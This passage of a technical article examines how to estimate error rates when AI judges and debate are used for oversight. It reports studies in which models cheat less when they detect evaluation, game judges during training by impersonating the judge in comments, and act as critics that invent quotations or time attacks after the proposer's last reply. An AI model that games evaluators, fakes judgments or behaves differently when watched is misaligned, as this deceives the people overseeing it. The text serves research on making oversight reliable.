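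One cautious response is to treat the number of confirmed discoveries as a minimum. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this when it used an AI monitor to look for models cheating during tests. It estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by checking it against examples that people had identified by hand, but still reported the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This was sensible because cheating that people can identify is probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

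### From the detection rate to the error rate

A detection rate tells us what happens when a flawed argument appears, but not how often one appears. The error rate depends on both. Let $d$ be the probability that the critic names the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer. Let $r_1$ be the probability that the judge rejects the answer if the critic names the flaw, and $r_0$ the probability if the critic does not. Then

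$$f = d(1-r_1) + (1-d)(1-r_0).$$

In the table of 200 debates, $d = 0.75$, $r_1 = 135/150 = 0.90$ and $r_0 = 20/50 = 0.40$. This gives $f = 0.075 + 0.15$, or 22.5%, as before. The overall error rate is still $e = p(1-s) + (1-p)f$. Planting flaws helps testers measure $f$, and the sound arguments help them measure $s$, the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer. But the testers choose how many flaws to plant, so their test can't measure $p$, the share of proposed answers that are correct.

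Suppose $s$ is 95%. If 1% of the answers in real use are wrong, the judge wrongly accepts about 0.2% of all answers, and the overall error rate is 5.2%, nearly all of it false rejections. If 40% are wrong, the judge wrongly accepts 9% of all answers, and the overall error rate is 12%. Testers who planted flaws in half of the arguments would measure an error rate of about 14%, which differs from the real rate in both cases.

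Error seeding can estimate the missing share, but it relies on the same detection rate. Suppose the company in the seeding example ran 1,000 real debates and its judge rejects an answer exactly when the critic finds a flaw. The estimate of 10 natural flawed arguments implies that 1% of the debates contained a flawed argument and 0.2% ended in false acceptance. With the 15 obfuscated arguments included, 2.5% contained a flawed argument and 1.7% ended in false acceptance. The testers would have underestimated both how common flawed arguments were and how often the critics missed them, so the actual rate of false acceptance would be more than eight times their estimate.

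### Can testers plant an obfuscated argument?

In the original problem, neither debater knows where the flaw is. A planted flaw can still produce a true obfuscated argument, even though whoever planted it knows its location, because the definition concerns what the debaters can find. The testers can keep the location secret from both debaters. They would keep it from the proposer too, since cross-examination might expose a proposer that knew it.

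Keeping the secret is not enough, because most planted flaws are local mistakes, such as a wrong sign in an equation. They may be hard to find in a long argument, but a critic that can read every step carefully will find them. In the RSA-2048 example, a critic can examine the claim that the number has no prime factor smaller than $X$ and still not know whether it is false. Tests with ordinary planted flaws measure how well critics search, and they may greatly overestimate how well critics handle steps that are hard to evaluate.

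To plant a flaw that is hard for the critic to find, testers can use a computation that they know how to undo. For example, they can build their own version of the RSA-2048 question, in which the dishonest debater claims that each of 1,000 intervals contains no factor. The critic cannot tell which claim is false without factoring the number, but the testers know because they chose the primes.

A judge can learn to distrust a list of claims that nobody can check, a weakness this construction shares with Barnes and Christiano's own example, as they recognized. They add that an argument counts as obfuscated only if the honest debater also cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if there were one.

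A long computation can meet this condition. The testers run a program for a trillion steps and save its memory after every billion, which produces a record with 1,000 segments. To make the flawed version, they flip one bit of memory at the end of a randomly chosen segment and run the program correctly from there, keeping the result only if the final output changes. They tell the critic that this output is wrong, but let it rerun only 20 segments. The critic cannot narrow down the location by checking the memory in the middle of the record, because it has no correct copy to compare it with, so it has a 2% chance of finding the bad segment.

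The sound record looks just like the flawed one. If another critic attacks it under the same limits, the judge can't tell the two apart unless someone finds the bad segment. So a judge who accepts 95% of the sound records will also accept about 95% of the flawed records in which the critic finds nothing. Since the critic fails 98% of the time, $f$ will be about 93% if the judge always rejects a record with a proven error.

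The testers can predict this result without running the debates, so they learn little from it about how well debate works. It is mainly useful for testing other ways of estimating the error rate. The testers could give the transcripts to auditors who do not know the answers and have the same limits as the critic. If the auditors report that $f$ is 5%, the testers will know that the auditors' method misses obfuscated arguments. The testers could also let the critic rerun more segments and measure how quickly $f$ falls.

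To learn how often debaters could build obfuscated arguments on ordinary questions, testers need a red team. The red team starts with false claims that resemble the target questions and follows the 2020 recipe without working out which of its sub-claims are false. The testers know that the conclusion is false, but nobody knows where the flaw is. Suppose the red team argues for 100 false claims and wins 30 of the debates. The testers then give those 30 arguments to stronger reviewers with much more time, who find the flaw in 18. In those 18, the critic missed something that others could find. The other 12 are candidates for true obfuscation, though even stronger reviewers might find flaws in some of them.

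The result of 12 in 100 would measure how often a red team with those skills succeeds when it tries. A better red team might succeed more often. The result also leaves out how often a proposer would try in real use, which depends on the proposer's training.

Incorrect proofs from the history of mathematics are another possible source of flawed arguments. Barnes and Christiano note that some fooled people for years. Testers could use proofs whose errors mathematicians have since located, and score the critic against the published correction. They would have to choose recent examples, because a model's training data may cover the well-known ones.

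### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that the debaters behave as they would in real use. AI models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, as AISI's work on monitoring shows. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

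A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement Anthropic made using the internal states of its model Mythos 5.2. The measurement linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The post argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large these effects were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

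A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

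In a debate test, a critic that suspects planted flaws may search more carefully than it would in real use, which would make the detection rate too high. A proposer trying to appear honest may argue less persuasively for a wrong answer, which would make $f$ too low. A model could also deliberately miss flaws to hide its abilities, which would make the detection rate too low.

People can react to such expectations too. While building Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians partway through that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the other clinicians' agreement did not change. If half of the arguments in a test are flawed, a critic or judge may likewise become more suspicious than in ordinary work.

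Testers cannot solve the problem by analyzing only the runs in which the model does not mention a test. If a critic mentioned one in 96% of 500 debates, only 20 would remain. If it found the flaw in 15 of those, the measured detection rate would be 75%, but with so few debates the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The critic may also have suspected a test in some of the remaining debates without writing it down.

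A better approach is to randomly choose which debates include a line announcing a test, as in the Fable experiment. If the critic finds 90% of the flaws with the line and 75% without it, the testers know that awareness of the test affects how many flaws it finds. The 75% may still be too high, because the critic may suspect a test even without the line. Testers can make the critic less suspicious by hiding a few planted flaws among real debates, which error seeding requires anyway.

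The planted arguments must look like the real ones. McAleese and colleagues checked this by training models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did better, so today's critics may recognize signs of editing that people overlook. Testers can repeat this check with a model as capable as the critic. If that model can tell planted arguments from real ones, the critic may be finding the flaws by looking for signs of editing, and its detection rate may not hold in real debates.

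## Consistency between repeated and side-swapped debates

Testers who plant flaws need to know which answers are wrong, and on most target questions nobody knows that. Testers can still hold two debates about the same question and compare the verdicts. If one verdict is yes and the other is no, one of them must be wrong.

The general idea comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), a paper on how people could test AI systems that outperform them. The method looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, Argentina cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those estimates must be wrong, though nobody can tell which.

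Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people do, sometimes fails consistency checks. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who should win. Yet in some positions, doing so changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Large changes were rare. Of 200,000 such positions, only 0.09% had evaluations that changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

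### Ways to repeat a debate

Testers can apply the idea to debate in several ways:

- They can swap the debaters, either by changing who speaks first or by having each defend the answer the other had defended.
- They can rerun the debate on the same question and let the debaters write new arguments.
- They can hold one debate about a claim and another about its negation. The judge should accept exactly one of the two.
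- They can give the same transcript to several judges.

A consistency check can reveal only errors that depend on what the testers change. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small AI judges choose the better of two responses. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the judges' outputs, and repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts. Reversing the order of the responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

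Testers can reorder the arguments in a finished transcript if the debaters wrote them simultaneously, as in the experiments of Carro and colleagues. If the second speaker was replying to the first, the testers have to hold a new debate.

### How much error the disagreements reveal

Suppose testers hold two debates on each of many yes-or-no questions. Let $D$ be the share of questions on which the verdicts differ, and $b$ the share on which both verdicts are wrong. A disagreement contains exactly one wrong verdict and a shared error contains two, so there are $D + 2b$ wrong verdicts per question. Dividing by the two debates gives the average error rate:

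$$e = \frac{D}{2} + b.$$

The testers can observe $D$ but not $b$. If the verdicts differ on 10% of questions, the error rate is at least 5%. But both verdicts could be wrong on any share of the remaining 90%, so the error rate could be as high as 95%.

To narrow this down, testers need an assumption about $b$. If errors are independent between the two debates and equally likely on every question, then $D = 2e(1-e)$, which gives

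$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2D}}{2}.$$

For $D = 10\%$, the error rate is then about 5.3%, and both verdicts are wrong on only 0.3% of questions.

Obfuscated arguments violate this assumption because they make errors much more likely on some questions than on others. Suppose a dishonest debater has an obfuscated argument that wins with probability $w$ each time. On that question, two debates disagree with probability $2w(1-w)$ and are both wrong with probability $w^2$:

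| Chance that the argument wins ($w$) | Verdicts disagree ($D$) | Error revealed ($D/2$) | Error hidden ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 81% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An argument that works every time adds only to the hidden part of the error rate. Suppose such arguments lead to the wrong answer on 20% of the questions, while errors on the other 80% are independent and the overall disagreement rate is 10%. The error rate is then about 25%, although the testers still see 10% disagreement.

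The table also shows why a falling disagreement rate can be a bad sign. If a debater gets better at winning with an obfuscated argument, so that $w$ rises from 50% to 90%, disagreements become rarer but wrong verdicts become more common.

Holding more debates on each question helps a little. If 30 of 100 verdicts on a question are yes and 70 are no, at least 30% of them are wrong, whereas comparing random pairs of verdicts would give a lower bound of only about 21%. More debates can at most double the lower bound, and they can't detect errors on a question that the judge always gets wrong.

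The bound applies to the error rate averaged over the two speaking orders. For example, a judge might always be right when the honest debater speaks first but wrong on 10% of questions when the honest debater speaks second. The verdicts would then differ on 10% of questions, and a company that chose the order at random would have an average error rate of 5%.

### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

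Even very capable models make some errors only part of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every try for only 85.8% of the families.

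A single mistake was enough to fail a family, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tries, so this gap does not mean that 14% of their answers were wrong. If each verdict in a debate test had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, ten debates per question would produce some disagreement on about 26% of questions. Testers should therefore calculate $D$ from pairs of debates rather than from the share of questions with any disagreement.

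Each of the five models also succeeded at least once in every family, whereas a debate judge facing an obfuscated argument that always works might fail a whole family every time. Kelly and colleagues could count consistent mistakes because they had reference answers. Without those answers, a model that always gave the same wrong answer would have looked reliable.

### Position bias

Some judges tend to favor the side presented first, and others the side presented second, which is called position bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested AI judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons between two responses. Reversing the order of the responses changed 32% of the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. When the two verdicts on a comparison differ, one must be wrong, so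 the average error rate is at least half the share of changed verdicts, or 16% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 6% to 7% for the MiniMax models.

The true error rate can be much higher than the flips reveal. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46.3% of the LLMBar comparisons. If it did about equally well in both orders, its error rate was about 54%, and the flips revealed less than a third of its errors.

Shaik and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their judges were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdicts flipped and on 60% to 69% of those whose verdicts did not. A flip is therefore a useful warning, but many stable verdicts were wrong too. One judge, Qwen3-4B, flipped on 31.5% of pairs, and errors on those pairs contributed about 16 percentage points to its overall error rate. Errors on stable pairs contributed at least another 21 points, since it was right on at most 69% of them.

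Position bias also appears in debates, which neither team's flip test involved. Carro and colleagues showed their judges every debate in both orders. When the correct statement came second, three small open models were right 58.6%, 53.5% and 29.3% of the time, the last much worse than guessing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The readers were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

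The direction of the bias also varies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias toward the second debater when debaters take turns. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favored the second of the two verdicts listed in its instructions. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction, and need to either measure the bias for their own judge and protocol or use both orders equally often.

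Irrelevant features other than order can also change a verdict. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to include fallacies, add jargon, make them longer or exploit first impressions. Across 369 participants, this moved judgments toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. They kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary changes in style would probably have a smaller effect. Testers could use similar rewrites as another consistency check.

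### Debating a claim and its negation

In proposer-critic debate, negation provides information that reruns cannot. The testers have the proposer defend a claim in one debate and its exact negation in another, and they don't tell the judge about the pairing. Exactly one of the two is true, so the share of correct answers, $p$, is 50% by design. The acceptance rate is then

$$a = \frac{s + f}{2},$$

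where $s$ is the probability that the judge accepts a true claim and $f$ the probability that it accepts a false one. Since $s$ cannot exceed 100%, $f$ must be at least $2a - 1$. If the judge accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the testers will see an acceptance rate of 62.5%. They can conclude without any reference answers that $f$ is at least 25%.

This check can expose an obfuscated argument that fools the judge every time. In the RSA-2048 example, a judge might accept the claim that the number has no other prime factors, because the critic cannot say which interval contains one. In the second debate, the same judge might accept the primality test's proof that the number does have other factors. The two verdicts would contradict each other, even though rerunning either debate would always give the same verdict.

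The negation check fails if the judge accepts a false claim and rejects its true negation. That could happen when the only honest argument is long and the critic can make it look doubtful. The check also adds little if the debaters already defend opposite answers before the same judge, because the second debate then resembles a side swap. The result comes from claims that testers assigned to the proposer, which may be easier or harder to refute than the wrong answers the proposer would choose itself.

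Passing a negation check is weak evidence of accuracy if the system has learned to pass it. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of an event and its negation, the two added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100% on 10.9% of questions. Telling the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut this to 2.9%. But forecasts for paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 points on 17.3% of questions, up from 12.5%. Testers should keep some checks out of training to tell whether consistency has improved more generally.

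### Juries of AI judges

Asking several judges about the same transcript is cheaper than holding new debates, but judges often make the same mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. If both have error rate $e$, then

$$D = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho).$$

The error rate implied by a 10% disagreement rate depends on the correlation $\rho$. It is 5.3% with $\rho = 0$, as before, 11% with $\rho = 0.5$, and 50% with $\rho = 0.8$. Testers can't work out $\rho$ from the disagreement rate $D$ alone, so they need some questions with reference answers.

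Yang and colleagues measured $\rho$ in juries that sampled the same model several times, and found values of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Adding votes therefore improved accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Repeating a whole debate would also vary the arguments, which might make the errors less correlated than in these juries.

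Models from different companies often make the same errors, so comparing their verdicts misses many of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two such judges, each with a typical error rate of 8%, would disagree on about 6.5% of pairs, which would reveal an error rate of only 3.2%.

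Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

A jury of five open-weight models, each with two prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21, so its ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The votes of the three frontier judges were worth only 1.4. Adding five weaker judges to a group of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent jury can be less accurate. The majority verdict of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

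Even judges that work very differently can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, three language models made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of this agreement may reflect debatable labels, because the human raters had disagreed about most of the items that had several raters.

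Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems. In one dataset in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

Judges should also vote before they discuss a case. When Carro and colleagues let copies of the same model deliberate, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, so discussion can turn a visible disagreement into a shared error. *SLMJury* (2026) likewise found that no group of AI judges did better after discussion than its strongest member judging alone.

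### Using a consistency score

A consistency score gives a lower bound on the error rate and can also help testers compare judges. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested on LLMBar, the more accurate ones flipped their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate. But this was one dataset, and even a perfect consistency score does not show that a judge is accurate enough to rely on. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer argument will give the same verdict in either order.

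Testers can also use disagreements to identify verdicts that need another look. A company may not have to run every debate twice. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. For their most predictable judge, the classifier ranked a pair that would flip above one that would not 85% of the time. The company could rerun the debates most likely to flip, plus a random sample of the rest to check the classifier.

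An adversarial search looks for versions of a question that produce contradictions. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures in Leela this way as by random sampling. Such a search is good for finding weaknesses, but the share of contradictions it finds doesn't estimate $D$ on the target questions, and finding none doesn't show that the system is accurate.

To estimate the error rate itself, testers have to check some of the cases in which the verdicts agree. Suppose they hold two debates on each of 1,000 questions and the verdicts agree on 900. Experts examine a random 100 of those 900 and find that both verdicts were wrong in 4, which suggests that both are wrong on 3.6% of all questions. The experts don't need to examine the 100 questions on which the verdicts disagree, because each has exactly one wrong verdict. Those 100 wrong verdicts are 5% of the 2,000 verdicts,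 so the error rate is about $5\% + 3.6\% = 8.6\%$. The estimate will still be too low if the arguments that misled the judge twice also mislead the experts.

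## How training against the judge changes the error rate

The tests described so far measure the error rate for fixed debaters. That rate may no longer apply if a company then trains the debaters using the judge's verdicts as rewards. The usual training method, reinforcement learning, changes the debaters by making them more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward.

The false acceptance rate $f$ can rise even if the judge stays the same, because $f$ is an average over the wrong answers that the proposer happens to give. Suppose that 5% of a proposer's wrong answers come with a kind of argument that fools the judge 90% of the time, and that the judge accepts only 5% of the others. Then

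$$f = 0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 9\%.$$

If training raises the share of wrong answers accompanied by the persuasive kind of argument to 60%, $f$ becomes $0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.05$, or 56%.

Training the critic can lower $f$, because a better critic finds more real flaws. But a critic rewarded for every rejection can also learn to persuade the judge to reject correct answers, which lowers $s$.

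### Training without a critic

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how $f$ changes in training without debate. Two small Qwen2.5 models solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a separate judge assessed each solution without seeing the reference answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers before training. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, with five of the judges:

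| Judge | $f$ before training | $f$ in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy before | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

Three of these judges started with nearly the same false acceptance rate and ended at 76%, 86% and 89%. Every judge became much less reliable, though within each model family the larger judge declined less. Judged by the acceptance rate alone, this can look like progress. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted 47% of the model's answers to held-out questions before training and 58% afterward, although accuracy had not changed.

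The answers that the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could easily have pointed out this error, so the experiment shows how far $f$ can rise without obfuscated arguments.

Wang also trained both models with true rewards, based on the reference answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one showed no clear improvement. The judges therefore don't explain why the smaller model failed to improve, though they probably explain why its accuracy fell so far in some runs. Faulty scoring explains little of the rise in $f$. Of 300 accepted answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, Wang found that 17 were right.

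Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a single model, Qwen3-4B, both wrote and judged the answers. Training raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94% and $f$ from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. In a test that allowed written reasoning, accuracy was 84% before training, and the acceptance rate after training exceeded accuracy by only about 9 percentage points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but few answers were wrong.

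Other judges shared many of the errors. A jury of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterward, averaged over three runs. A second judge not used in training may therefore miss many of the errors that training adds.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one helped a great deal, and it then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems, and a judge that solves a problem itself accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The change offers little protection on target questions that the judge cannot solve.

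### Training with a critic

Training can also lower the error rate when the judge has an opponent's help, as in debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to defend assigned answers to questions about stories. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not when the researchers trained models for consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent.

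In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and let it choose its own answers. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the study. When the judge tried to solve the problems itself, it got about 67% right. The trained model started slightly below that level and quickly overtook it. Its rewards depended only on the judge's votes and some penalties for length and format. The researchers measured the results against reference answers, on questions they had kept out of training.

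Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true rewards. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

The two-point difference matters less than what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell as training continued without a critic, but stayed close to its peak with debate. A company without reference answers would not know when to stop training, so it would benefit from a method that does not depend on the timing.

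The comparison uses three training runs without a critic, four with debate and one with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, which is known as reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the model did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

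### Matthews correlation

To track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In the earlier notation, with $C$ for correct and $W$ for wrong answers and subscripts for accepted ($a$) and rejected ($r$),

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_a W_r - W_a C_r}{\sqrt{(C_a + W_a)(C_a + C_r)(W_r + W_a)(W_r + C_r)}}.$$

The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right and −1 if every verdict is wrong. It is 0 if the judge is equally likely to accept a correct answer and a wrong one, even if the judge is usually right because most answers are correct. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

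The link to the error rates is easier to see in another form of the equation. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $a$ the acceptance rate,

$$\text{MCC} = (s - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

The coefficient mostly depends on the difference between $s$ and $f$, so it can stay the same while both change. Suppose two judges each assess 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $f$ | Error rate | MCC |
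|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 665 | 120 | 40% | 15.5% | 0.61 |
| Strict judge | 535 | 30 | 10% | 19.5% | 0.61 |

If debate training turned the lenient judge into the strict one, the MCC would stay the same, but $f$ would fall by three quarters and the judge would reject nearly five times as many correct answers. The stable MCC in the debate runs is good evidence that the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, but it does not establish that $f$ stayed the same.

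### Word limits for the critic

The good result with debate depended on limiting the length of critiques. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and penalized the critic for exceeding them, but let it reason privately at greater length. In a post about the study, they explain that in preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost all problems, and the model's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless something restricts the debaters.

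Even with the limits, the critic learned to attack correct solutions. The researchers had told it to confirm them, but attacking them earned more reward, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the 150-word limit, its critiques became more aggressive, with bold text and emphatic language.

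This got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique made this judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the model's accuracy close to the level it reached with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

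Changing the word limit can change the error rate, so a rate measured under one limit may not hold under another. The limit also affects which flaws a critic can expose. A critic can point out a wrong sum in one sentence, but refuting an obfuscated argument, if the critic could find a refutation at all, might take far more than 150 words.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate solutions to easier mathematics problems before a weaker judge, and it went less well. The model's solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call a solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues point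 out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the problems before training began, whereas their own model still had to learn both to solve and to critique.

The proposer's solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training favors the answers that the judge accepts more often. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 30% and 5%. The judge still accepts correct answers at six times the rate of wrong ones, so the proposer has good reason to solve the problem. But if 70% of the answers are correct, the judge's error rate rises from 19% to about 50%.

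If a company uses debate to train a model and then uses the model without running debates, as Kenton and colleagues intend, it can tolerate false rejections during training as long as the answers keep improving. If it relies on the verdicts themselves, it needs the error rate to be low with the trained debaters.

A harsh or erratic judge may do lasting damage even in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that learning through debate is brittle when the judge's feedback is noisy, so a judge that is not fully reliable may disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what the model learns. It also shows that having the debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

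### Selecting answers in place of training

Testers can imitate some effects of training without changing a model. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading a critique, a weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

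Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ solutions at random and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If a pool contains $N$ solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to $N$ for the highest, and the same solution can be drawn more than once, selection picks the solution with rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the chance of picking the top one is 2% for $n = 1$ and 18% for $n = 10$, so a larger $n$ simulates stronger training of the proposer. Reversing the ranking selects the most damaging critiques, which simulates training the critic.

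On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference to accuracy. The main experiment used only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small effect.

In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests a possible explanation, that a trained critic may be useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one. Selecting among a few dozen solutions may not be enough to reach that point.

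One of the programming problems shows how selection favors critiques that convince the judge. A proposed program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. For a center with two neighbors, its formula gave 6. The correct value is 5, because the first step from the center reaches one neighbor and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The critique that most persuaded the judge also gave a wrong value, 4. The judge gave the program no chance of being correct, which was the right verdict.

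Best-of-$n$ selection is a limited substitute for training because it can only choose among outputs the model already produces, whereas training can gradually build up a strategy the model almost never used at first. It also selects separately for each question, so it cannot teach the model a habit that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. If selection raises $f$, a company gets a warning before it spends compute on training, but training may still raise $f$ even if selection leaves it unchanged.

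### Measuring during training

A company that trains against a judge should therefore repeat the measurement as training goes on. How often depends on the judge. In Wang's runs with the smaller model, $f$ had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% after about 14 steps with the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge and about 49 steps with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. Training runs can also differ by chance, so measurements from one run are a poor substitute for measurements from the next. Wang trained the larger model against the Qwen2.5-7B judge four times, changing only the random seed. In one run $f$ had risen halfway from its starting value to 100% by step 51, in two others by steps 88 and 90, and in the last it had not done so after 150 steps.

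The test questions should be new, because a model may learn which wrong answers the judge accepts on particular training questions. But much of what it learns is probably more general. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards on new questions stayed closer to rewards on training questions when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from reference answers. They suggest this is because a judge has similar weaknesses on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. New questions can therefore reveal many of the tricks a model has learned.

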